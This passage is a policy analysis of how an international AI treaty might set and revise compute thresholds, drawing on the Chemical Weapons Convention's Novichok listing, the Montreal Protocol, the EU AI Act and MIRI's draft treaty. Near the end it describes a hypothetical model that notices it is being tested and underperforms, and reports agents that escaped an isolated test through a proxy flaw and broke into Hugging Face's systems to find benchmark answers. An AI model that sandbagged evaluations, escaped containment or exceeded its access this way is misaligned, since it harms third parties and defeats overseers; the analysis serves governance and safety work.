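| Expiry unless renewed | Nobody, because the treaty sets the date | Whoever can block renewal can end the limit | Until the expiry date | The old number, then any fallback in the treaty |
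| Provisional change by staff | The Director-General | Nobody at first, then the council | A day | The new number, until it lapses |

Amending a treaty is too slow a way to update a number that goes out of date every year. Scher and colleagues point out that states have never formally amended the Non-Proliferation Treaty or the Outer Space Treaty. Treaties that rely on technical lists therefore often put them in an annex that can be changed by a simpler procedure, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does.

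### Twenty-seven months to list Novichok

The convention has three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains the most dangerous, which have few or no peaceful uses. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) reports that the schedules did not change between April 1997 and June 2020. They left out the Novichoks, a group of nerve agents developed by the Soviet Union. Attackers used one of these agents against Sergei Skripal in Salisbury on 4 March 2018.

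A member state can propose a change to a schedule. The Executive Council then has 90 days to make a recommendation, and if it supports the change, other states have 90 days to object. If none do, the change takes effect 180 days after the Director-General announces its approval. If any state objects, the decision goes to the next annual conference of all members, which can approve the change by a two-thirds vote if it cannot reach consensus.

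The table shows the Novichok proposal's progress through this procedure. The last column shows how far out of date a compute limit would have become in the same time if the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold a year, a rate within the range of published estimates.

| Date | Step | Months since the attack | Drift of a compute limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 October 2018 | Canada, the Netherlands and the United States propose adding two families of Novichoks | 7 | 2.8-fold |
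| 14 January 2019 | The Executive Council recommends the proposal | 10 | 4.5-fold |
| April 2019 | Russia objects | 13 | 7-fold |
| 27 November 2019 | The conference adopts the change | 21 | 23-fold |
| 7 June 2020 | The change takes effect | 27 | 56-fold |

The first date comes from the conference's decision, OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz 2020) gives 25 October, the date of the document containing the proposal. OPCW (2020) confirms that the change took effect 180 days after the Director-General notified member states on 10 December 2019.

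The last figure in the table is 6^(27/12) ≈ 56. After 27 months, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would permit capabilities that needed 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start, which is more compute than Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. To restore the original level of protection, the limit would have to fall to about 1.8 × 10²² FLOP.

A proposal can also be out of date by the time it takes effect. Suppose a government had proposed a limit in month 7 that exactly made up for the drift so far. When the limit took effect 20 months later, it would have been about 20 times too high. Governments would have to propose a limit suited to the day it took effect, or preferably to some later date, which would require them to agree on a forecast.

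Russia's objection caused only part of the delay. If no state had objected, the change could have taken effect in October 2019, after 19 months and a 17-fold drift. Russia used the extra time to bargain. The council had not recommended Russia's own proposal, made in November 2018, because members disagreed about one of its five parts. Costanzi and Koblentz report that Russia dropped that part in September 2019, and the conference then adopted both proposals by consensus. The delay had some benefit, since the schedules gained two other families of nerve agents and Russia accepted the result.

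Governments were also slow to start the procedure. Western governments knew about the Novichoks by the 1990s but kept them out of the treaty negotiations, partly to protect intelligence sources and partly to avoid publicising a new weapon. A former Soviet chemist published their structures about a decade before the Salisbury attack, but no government proposed listing them in that time. The same could happen with AI. A company that found a much cheaper training method would want to keep it secret, and a government that knew about it might too. Even a proposal to cut the limit tenfold could reveal to other developers that such a method existed.

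### Why using Novichok was already illegal

Novichok was illegal as a weapon even while it was missing from the schedules, because the convention defines chemical weapons by their purpose. Under its general purpose criterion, every toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or research into protection, and keeps only types and amounts that fit that purpose. Attempted assassination is not a permitted purpose, so the convention prohibited the Salisbury attack.

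The schedules determine what governments must declare and what inspectors routinely check. Since June 2020, a state that makes the listed Novichoks for protective research has had to declare the facility and accept inspections. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes are exempt. States do not have to declare facilities they have already dismantled. In April 2018 Russia announced that it would demolish the centre where former Soviet scientists say the Novichoks originated. Costanzi and Koblentz note that if Russia did so before the listing took effect, it would not have to declare the site. AI developers could also exploit a slow revision by finishing large runs before a lower limit took effect.

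The updated list was soon inadequate. In August 2020, a nerve agent poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. *Bringing "Novichok" nerve agents under control*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, describes the agent as another Novichok, apparently with a different chemical branch, which the new entries did not cover. The entries based on the Western proposal covered two large families, but Russia's covered only one compound with that branch. Four months before the poisoning, Costanzi and Koblentz had recommended listing the rest of that compound's family. The poisoning was still illegal under the general purpose criterion.

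Besides setting numerical limits, the MIRI draft has a general ban in Article I on activities that "materially advance toward" superintelligence, so a government could object to a dangerous run even if an outdated limit allowed it. But the draft lets developers carry out runs below 10²² FLOP without oversight or approval, and a developer accused of breaking Article I could cite that permission.

A general prohibition is also harder to apply to AI. After the Salisbury attack, laboratories could identify the chemical, and nobody could claim that it had a peaceful purpose. Before an AI model exists, experts may disagree about whether training it would materially advance progress towards superintelligence. The general purpose criterion lets states condemn an attack after it happens, even if the chemical was missing from the lists. An AI treaty needs to stop a dangerous training run beforehand,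 so it depends much more on keeping its numerical threshold up to date.

### Changes that one country cannot hold up

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts substances that damage the ozone layer, and it has separate procedures for changing a limit and for adding a substance. The parties can adopt an "adjustment" at one of their regular meetings to tighten the limits on substances the treaty already covers. If they try and fail to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries voting. The adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it. Adding a substance requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

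In September 2007, the parties used an adjustment to bring forward the phase-out of one group of refrigerant chemicals by ten years, and the change took effect in May 2008. They added another group through the Kigali Amendment in October 2016, but the amendment did not come into force until January 2019, and the United States did not ratify it until 2022.

An adjustment still normally takes at least a year, because parties must receive the proposal at least six months before the meeting and the change takes effect six months after they are formally notified of it. A compute limit would drift about sixfold in that time, much as it would under the chemical weapons procedure if nobody objected. Unlike under that procedure, one party's objection does not lengthen the process. But the United States and China would have to accept that other countries could outvote them on national security, a much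 bigger concession than the Montreal Protocol requires of them.

The European Commission can act faster. Under Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act, it can change the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by a delegated act, a legal measure that does not go through the full legislative process. After the Commission consults experts from the member states and drafts the measure, Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, have three months to object. Either can extend this period by another three months. If neither objects, the new threshold takes effect. At a rate of sixfold a year, the compute threshold would drift 1.6-fold in the initial three months and 2.4-fold in the full six. The Commission would also need time to draft the measure.

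Opponents of the change therefore have to organise a majority in time to block it, whereas in the other procedures its supporters have to organise one to pass it. The Commission holds this power for five years from August 2024. The power renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects, and either can revoke it sooner. EU governments accept such a powerful secretariat partly because they have decades of experience with it and can challenge its decisions in court. They might be less willing to let it tighten a ban than to let it tighten a duty to test and report.

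*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) supports giving regulators this kind of power but notes that the Act does not address how experts would choose the new number. It suggests adjusting the threshold whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best. That would bring the procedure close to automatic indexing.

### Indexing and expiry dates

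A treaty could index a ban by dividing its limit every year by *g*, the yearly efficiency factor. Council members would not need to agree on each reduction, but someone would still have to choose *g*. If the treaty used a factor of 3 and the true factor was 10, the limit would be 11 times too high after two years and 37 times too high after three. If the treaty used 10 and the true factor was 3, the limit would be too low by the same ratios and would ban many harmless models.

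An index can be disputed even when its data are much better than those on AI. The United States raises Social Security benefits in line with a consumer price index compiled by a large statistical office. In 1996 a commission of economists concluded that the index overstated inflation by about 1.1 percentage points a year. Nobody can observe an AI capability as directly as the price of bread. Whoever estimated *g* would have to choose the tests, decide when two models were equally capable, and judge whether the developers' compute figures were accurate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* distinguishes falls in the compute needed for a fixed capability from gains in capability at a fixed amount of compute. The estimators would have to measure the first, because only that gives a rate this index can use.

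A ban would also remove much of the evidence, because nobody could legally train new models at the largest sizes. Under Article XIII of the MIRI draft, staff can require tests of models from declared runs within the limits and use the results to decide whether the thresholds need to change. The tests would give them some information, but methods may improve faster for large runs than for small ones.

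Erben and colleagues consider a different index, which would keep the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. It would suit a rule meant to cover only the most advanced models. But a company could influence the threshold by disclosing a large run or keeping it secret, and the index would not capture efficiency gains. Erben and colleagues prefer continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, possibly with a minimum time between changes and an emergency procedure. They also suggest that regulators publish non-binding projections of future thresholds to help developers plan runs that take two to six months.

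For a ban, even a cautious index could help a lot. Suppose the treaty reduces the limit threefold every year, and efficiency improves sixfold. After 27 months the limit would be 2^(27/12) ≈ 4.8 times too high, compared with 56 times under a fixed limit. The council could correct the remaining gap when it agreed to. Negotiators would still have to choose a rate, and a country that expected to fall behind might want a lower one, but they would choose it before anyone knew which company's run it would stop.

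An expiry date forces governments to return to the subject, but it also gives power to anyone who can block renewal. In 2015 the UN Security Council created a body to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate in 2017, and the body closed. If a compute limit ended on its expiry date, a government that opposed it could likewise end it by blocking renewal. The treaty could instead make the limit fall to a stricter number on that date unless the council agreed on another. Governments that wanted a looser limit would then have to seek agreement.

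### The 30-day power in the MIRI draft

Article III of the draft by Scher and colleagues gives staff two ways to change a trigger. Ordinarily, the Director-General proposes a change, and either the United States or China can veto it. If "inaction poses a security risk", the Director-General can immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the cluster size that requires monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. That change lasts 30 days and then needs the approval of the Executive Council, where each member has a veto.

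The draft does not define a security risk, require any particular evidence, or limit the size of the change. Suppose staff test a model trained with 2 × 10²³ FLOP and find that it performs as well as older models trained with 10²⁴. The Director-General cuts the limit to 2 × 10²³. A company that has approval for a run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP now has to stop.

The lower limit stays only if both governments approve the change within 30 days. If either refuses or they reach no decision, the limit returns to 10²⁴ on day 31. A government that wanted the old limit back could therefore prolong the discussion until the 30 days ran out. Staff could still order the company's run to pause, but that order would also be subject to a veto.

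The change may also be open to veto during the first 30 days. Another paragraph of Article III lets each council member veto staff decisions, with no exception for emergencies. If that veto applies from the first day, the Director-General has no guaranteed period in which the change stands. The treaty would have to specify which paragraph takes priority.

The emergency power does little about gradual progress. If progress makes a limit six times too permissive over a year, the limit becomes only about 16% more permissive in any 30 days, which is hard to call an emergency. The power is better suited to a sudden discovery, like the new training method in the example, and the ordinary procedure would still have to deal with slower changes.

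The draft also does not address whether the Director-General may make the same change again on day 31. If so, he or she could keep it in force indefinitely without the council's approval. The Director-General could easily evade a rule against repeating the same change by choosing a slightly different number. A better rule would allow one renewal, and only if staff published important evidence that they did not have the first time. The council should also have to vote by about day 25, so that a government that wanted the change to lapse would have to oppose it openly.

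*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related draft on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a different rule for day 31. Its council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. If the council cannot reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority of those voting decides. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could keep the change even if the United States and China both opposed it. Emergency cuts would stay in force more often, but the two governments would have less reason to sign.

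A treaty could also keep the veto but let a change take effect unless members agree to stop it. The UN resolution that accompanied the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran did this. If one of the governments in the deal complained of a serious violation, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that decision. Britain, France and Germany started this process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, although Russia and China disputed that this was legal. A similar rule for a compute limit would keep the Director-General's cut in force until both council members agreed to reverse it. To limit the power this gives staff, the treaty might apply the rule only to cuts of up to, say, tenfold, and end each cut after a year unless the council had approved it.

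### Should loosening be as easy as tightening?

The emergency power in the MIRI draft covers "changes", which could include raising a limit. A Director-General might argue that inaction poses a security risk because a country urgently needs a stronger model to defend its networks. But a mistaken increase is much harder to undo than a mistaken cut, which would normally delay developers by a month. A site with 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation could perform about 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days, ten times the usual limit of 10²⁴. The usual limit would return on day 31, but the new model would still exist.

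The emergency power should therefore only allow tightening. If someone urgently needs a larger run for defence, the agency could authorise an exception under its existing power. An exception covers one known project under supervision, whereas a higher limit would apply to everyone.

Scher and colleagues see the consensus rule for lasting changes as protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits. The rule does provide that protection, but it also makes algorithmic progress harder to offset. The treaty could require consensus to raise the limit but let staff lower it unless both council members objected. Governments might then fear that the limit would only ever fall, and insist on a higher starting point or refuse to join. A scheduled review of each cut would reduce that fear, particularly if staff had to show that the lower limit was still necessary.

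A threshold for reporting or testing needs different treatment, because keeping it too low can also do harm. If raising it required consensus, one government could block the change and keep the agency busy with harmless models. Erben and colleagues would lower the EU's threshold only as a last resort, and prefer to use other rules when smaller training runs produce the same capabilities. Raising and lowering a threshold of this kind should require the same majority.

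## Combining a fixed line with staff judgment

However easily governments can revise a number, it will still cover some harmless models and leave out some dangerous ones. A treaty can let staff correct these errors, and there are four common ways to combine their judgment with a fixed line:

- a line that only starts an examination, after which staff decide whether to restrict the model
- a rebuttable presumption, under which the treaty covers every model above the line unless its developer or government shows that it should not
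- a power of designation, which lets staff bring in a model below the line if it meets listed criteria
- a catch-all clause, which lets staff act against a danger that the negotiators did not foresee

Whether a line starts an examination or creates a presumption matters mainly when the evidence is unclear. Suppose a line flags 108 training runs, as in the earlier example, and staff cannot reach a conclusion about 40 of them. Those 40 go ahead if the line only starts an examination. If it creates a presumption, they stay restricted until someone produces better evidence.

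The table extends that example, in which 10 of 1,000 runs are dangerous and the line flags 9 of them along with 99 harmless ones. Suppose staff who examine a run restrict it 90% of the time if it is dangerous and 5% of the time if it is harmless. If they have a power of designation, they also examine ten harmless runs below the line and have a 50% chance of finding the one dangerous run that the line missed.

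| Arrangement | Runs examined | Dangerous runs restricted (of 10) | Harmless runs restricted (of 990) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The line restricts automatically | 0 | 9 | 99 |
| Staff examine every run | 1,000 | 9 | 49.5 |
| Staff examine runs above the line | 108 | 8.1 | 5.0 |
| The same, plus designation | About 119 | 8.6 | 5.5 |

Using the line as a filter cuts wrongful restrictions by nine-tenths, because a harmless run is restricted only if both the line and the staff are wrong about it. It also lets through a slightly larger number of dangerous runs, because both have to be right to stop one. Designation catches about half of those additional runs. These figures assume that the line's errors and the staff's errors are unrelated, which may be too optimistic, because a new training method could keep a run below the line and also produce a model that the usual tests underrate.

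### The European presumption

The EU AI Act combines a presumption based on training compute with the European Commission's power to designate models. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if tests and benchmarks show that it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Erben and colleagues explain that high impact capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has them.

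The European Commission's *Article 52*, the official text as of July 2026, requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the line or learning that it will. With the notification, the developer may argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, so a general complaint that 10²⁵ is too low would not be enough. The Commission rejects the argument if the developer has not substantiated it.

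Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer. The duties seem to apply in the meantime, because the presumption takes effect without a Commission decision. This is tolerable when the duties are to test the model and manage its risks. If the same presumption led to a ban, a slow official could stop a harmless project by not replying.

The Commission can designate a model below the line on its own initiative or after a formal alert from its scientific panel. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the panel has 60 independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria: the model's number of parameters, training data, training compute, types of input and output, benchmark results, reach among businesses, and number of users. The Act does not weight the criteria, so two officials could apply them honestly and disagree. A developer can ask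 for a reassessment six months after a designation, but only if it has new reasons.

By early December 2026, there seems to have been no confirmed case of the Commission using these powers to designate a model below the line or accept a rebuttal. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began only on 2 August, and Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates its first formal requests to developers to 24 August. The shortage of cases could mean that no smaller model has deserved designation, or that the Commission has not had time to look. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the evaluation unit at 36 people. If the earlier projection of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 is right, a unit of that size would have between four and five models per person, not counting any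 smaller ones it designated.

The Commission did designate ChatGPT on 31 August, but under the Digital Services Act, which puts extra duties on search engines and platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine*, OpenAI had reported about 159 million users of ChatGPT's search function, well above that threshold. The Commission still had to decide whether a chatbot that searches the web is a search engine. The AI Act's threshold requires a similar judgment first, because it applies only to general-purpose models.

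### The conditional treaty and Article IV of the MIRI draft

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty in which compute serves as an "initial filter", a phrase they take from Heim and Koessler. National AI safety institutes would audit every model above the compute line during its development, with access to its inner workings. Developers would have to convince the institutes that the model posed no unacceptable risk from misuse, malfunction or loss of control. If an institute found such a risk, member states would have to ensure that development paused. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and management.

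Scholefield and colleagues do not give a number for the line. The institutes would choose it, revise it, decide how to count compute, and add other measures if they wished. So the line is fixed only in the sense that developers would know it at any given time. Letting the institutes revise it makes it easier to keep up with better algorithms, but governments would sign the treaty before knowing which models it covered.

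The standard for clearing a model is also demanding. The UK institute has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe, so an institute that took the treaty literally might never be convinced. Scholefield and colleagues suggest requiring developers to prove that risks are below a stated level, as nuclear regulators do. The US regulator's goal for reactors is a yearly chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000, but engineers can base such an estimate on decades of records on pumps and valves. The institutes would also have to accept one another's results, since security rules may keep each from examining foreign models closely. The proposal has no procedure to follow if the American institute clears a model that the Chinese institute considers dangerous.

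The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI sets fixed thresholds, but Article IV gives officials discretion both above and below 10²⁴ FLOP, where the ban begins. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a run needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who represent their governments and not the agency. The agency's staff can also refuse a run if they do not get enough access to its data. They can approve a set of small changes in advance, so the developer does not have to stop for each adjustment to the training.

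Once a run has started, staff can pause it if they see worrying capabilities or behaviour. A pause order can cover "a training run or class of training runs", so one bad result could stop every project that used the same method. Article IV doesn't define what counts as worrying, and the only remedy it gives a developer is a council member's veto of the order.

The agency can also relax the limits through exemptions. It can allow particular runs above the ban threshold and presume approval for a class of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The list of exempt uses is open-ended, because it includes "other activities deemed safe by the Director-General". If a government has halted a run for exceeding the limits, the run can resume if the agency approves. The council's veto again limits this power. Below 10²² FLOP, the agency has no power to examine a particular model, however capable it is.

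### Three invented cases

A comparison needs definite rules, so suppose that four treaties each use one of the following:

- A compute line bans any training run above 10²⁵ FLOP.
- A score trigger bans the release of any model that completes at least half its attempts at a simulated attack on a company network.
- Staff judgment lets the agency restrict any model that it finds dangerous.
- A combination presumes that every model above 10²⁵ FLOP is dangerous until its developer shows otherwise. Staff can inspect these models during development, exempt safe uses, designate smaller models on listed criteria, and order a 30-day hold in an emergency.

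The first case is a weather model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Existing weather models used much less compute. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast, released in 2023, on 32 chips for about four weeks, which even at full speed would be only about 2 × 10²² FLOP. That could still be enough to need approval under the MIRI draft. The compute line bans the larger model, which is a false alarm. The model doesn't set off the score trigger because it can't attack a network. Staff would probably clear it after looking at its data and outputs.

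Under the combination, the fixed line covers the weather model at first, and staff then exempt it. Exempting weather models as a class would avoid most of the delay, but staff would still have to check each model, because a developer could call a general model a weather model if it had trained on some weather data. The EU's rule covers only general-purpose models, so it avoids this false alarm by excluding a model that can only predict the weather. That limit would be less helpful if somebody built an equally narrow model for designing viruses, because the rule would exclude that model too.

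In the second case, a company trains a small model on the outputs of a much stronger one. The training takes 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below the compute line, but the small model completes 60% of the simulated attacks. The score trigger catches it only if someone runs the test. A treaty could require every developer to test every model, but this would be a heavy burden on thousands of harmless projects. If it requires tests only above a certain amount of training compute, the score trigger also depends on a compute line and misses the small model.

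Staff could restrict the student model if they heard about it, and under the combination they could designate it. They would probably depend on a tip from a customer, a security researcher or a rival. If the developer had already published the parameters, a designation would come too late to stop people from using the model. The criteria could also make it harder to designate. Under the EU's rules, the student would score low on size, data and compute, and if its only great strength was hacking, its developer could argue that it did not match the most advanced models overall. To cover such models, a treaty would need a criterion for exceptional ability in one dangerous field.

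The third case is a model trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP that completes only 20% of the attacks, although its weaker predecessor completed 55%. The model sometimes writes in its reasoning that it is probably in a test. It passes under the score trigger. The compute line still bans it, because nothing it does in the test can change how much compute went into its training. Staff could investigate the drop, and would have to decide how much suspicion justified a restriction.

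The presumption is most useful here because the developer has to explain the low score. If the model were below the line, staff would have to show that it was hiding something, which is much harder. Either way, staff would need close access to the model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows requests for access as full as the developer's own employees have, including to the model's parameters. With this access, staff could briefly retrain the model on successful attacks to see whether a hidden ability came back. The regulation also lets the Commission make the developer switch off logs of what the evaluators do, so that it is harder to prepare the model for their questions. But the model may have become worse at hacking, in which case the presumption delays a harmless product while its developer tries to prove that the model isn't hiding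 anything.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The fourth case is a real one from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. It used the ExploitGym benchmark in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, the attack began on 9 July. An agent found a previously unknown flaw in the proxy server through which the test environment fetched software, and used the flaw to reach the open internet. The agents then got into Hugging Face's working systems to look for the benchmark's answers. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions and found that customers' models and data sets were not affected.

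The compute line would probably have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI's leading models of 2026 were very likely trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and would have been banned. But it would also have banned every other model trained with that much compute, including those that never attacked anyone. If crossing the line had only required a report, the agency would have known about the models, but the test would still have gone ahead.

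The harm happened during the test that was meant to produce the score, so both the score trigger and staff who waited for the results would have been too late. Inspectors watching the agents live might have noticed the escape before the agents reached Hugging Face. But OpenAI ran the test itself and did not prevent the attack, so an outside inspector might not have done better.

The combination would have had the best chance of acting in time, but only with a rule about how developers run tests. Because the models were above the line, the treaty could have required isolation, live monitoring and an automatic halt as soon as an agent made an unapproved connection. That halt would also be a bright-line trigger, based on the agents' actions rather than their compute or scores. The halt might still have failed, because the agents left through a proxy they were allowed to use. An inspection beforehand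 might have been more useful in Anthropic's case. After the attack, the company reviewed more than 140,000 of its test runs and found three in which its models had entered other organisations' systems, after configuration errors left the test environments connected to the internet.

None of the three texts clearly provides such a rule. The MIRI draft's pause orders apply to training runs, so staff might have no power over a test of a finished model. Scholefield and colleagues would require more testing during development but do not specify how developers should contain the models. An institute could perhaps demand containment as part of a security audit.

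Whether the EU's AI Act covered the attack is disputed. Many lawyers think it did not, because the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. On that reading, the escape triggers the Act, so the EU could punish a company afterwards but could not have used the Act to stop this test.

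The Commission also depended on the company for its information. Brando Benifei, who led work on the Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a corporate blog post (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026). In the inquiry that followed, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details but had not found a breach by mid-October (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

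### How the four triggers compare

The entries in this table are judgments about four cases, not measurements.

| Trigger | False alarms | Misses | Delay for harmless models | Staff discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line | Weather model | Small cyber model | Permanent, unless the treaty changes | Low: how to count compute |
| Score trigger | None in these cases | Underperforming model and Hugging Face; also the small model if nobody tests it | Days, for testing | Moderate: how to run the test |
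| Staff judgment | Perhaps the underperforming model | Small model if nobody reports it; Hugging Face unless staff watch live | Weeks or months | High: nearly every step |
| Combination | Weather model until exempted; perhaps the underperforming model | Small model until designated; Hugging Face if monitoring fails | Days for an exempt class, otherwise weeks | Moderate: broad powers with limits |

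Combining the line with staff judgment makes errors easier to correct more than it prevents them. Staff exempt the weather model, and they can restrict the small cyber model after someone notices it. Both corrections depend on the agency having enough staff. An agency with too few would leave harmless models above the line waiting for exemptions and dangerous models below it unnoticed, and could end up with more errors than if it used a compute line alone.

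The cases also favour the combination somewhat, because three of them were chosen to expose a weakness in a fixed trigger. Most real models would be easier to classify. For a large general model with a high score that accurately reflects its abilities, all four triggers would produce the same result, and the compute line would produce it first and at the lowest cost.

### Whether a catch-all makes the line meaningless

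Critics can fairly object that a broad catch-all clause defeats the purpose of a fixed line, because the staff's opinion would decide every important case. If staff may restrict any model that "could cause serious harm", a company that stays below 10²⁵ FLOP has no assurance that it can release its model. A government cannot tell what it is giving up when it signs the treaty, and a Director-General under pressure from one member state could use the clause against another state's companies.

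An open-ended exemption can do the same above the line. If the Director-General can exempt anything he or she considers safe, a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP in practice bans only the runs he or she chooses not to exempt. Governments that object to staff power below the line should object to this too, though companies seeking exemptions probably won't.

The objection is strongest when the catch-all has the same consequence as the fixed line. Suppose staff wrongly use the catch-all against one in 50 harmless models. If each restriction lasts a year, developers of harmless models lose an average of 7.3 days. With a 30-day hold, the average loss is 0.6 days. A developer whose model is held still loses the full 30 days, but it does not lose the product. The delay may matter a great deal if a rival is about to release a similar model.

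A milder consequence also justifies acting on weaker evidence. In the earlier example, where a miss did 1,000 units of harm, a pause that did 100 units of harm was worthwhile above a probability of about 9%. If a 30-day hold does 10 units of harm, it is worthwhile above about 1%. The open category in the health regulations is tolerable partly because it obliges a government only to report an outbreak. A clause broad enough to cover unforeseen dangers will often be invoked on weak evidence, so its effects should be limited.

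The Commission's 2026 regulation limits an emergency power in a different way. The Commission can order urgent interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, but only if there is a risk of serious damage and preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the Act. The second condition protects developers who follow the rules, but it also prevents the Commission from using this power against a dangerous model whose developer has complied with every duty. The article that creates the power sets no maximum length for the measures. A treaty could instead drop the infringement requirement and add a strict time limit.

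One weakness of a time limit is that the danger may outlast the hold. The small cyber model would be as capable on day 31 as on day 1. Staff should therefore have to designate it under the listed criteria within the 30 days or lift the hold. If no criterion fit, they could ask the council to add one. The developer could appeal the designation in the usual way. If staff did not have to designate the model or lift the hold, they would be tempted to keep renewing it, and the temporary power would become the permanent ban that critics feared.

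Under these limits, the line would still determine which developers had to report before training, who had to produce the evidence, and what happened if the agency did nothing, none of which the catch-all settled. Above the line, a model would stay restricted until someone justified releasing it. Below the line, a model would stay unrestricted unless staff acted, and any restriction they imposed would end after 30 days unless they could support a designation. A company planning a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would still face some risk of interference, but it could estimate the likely consequences before it started.
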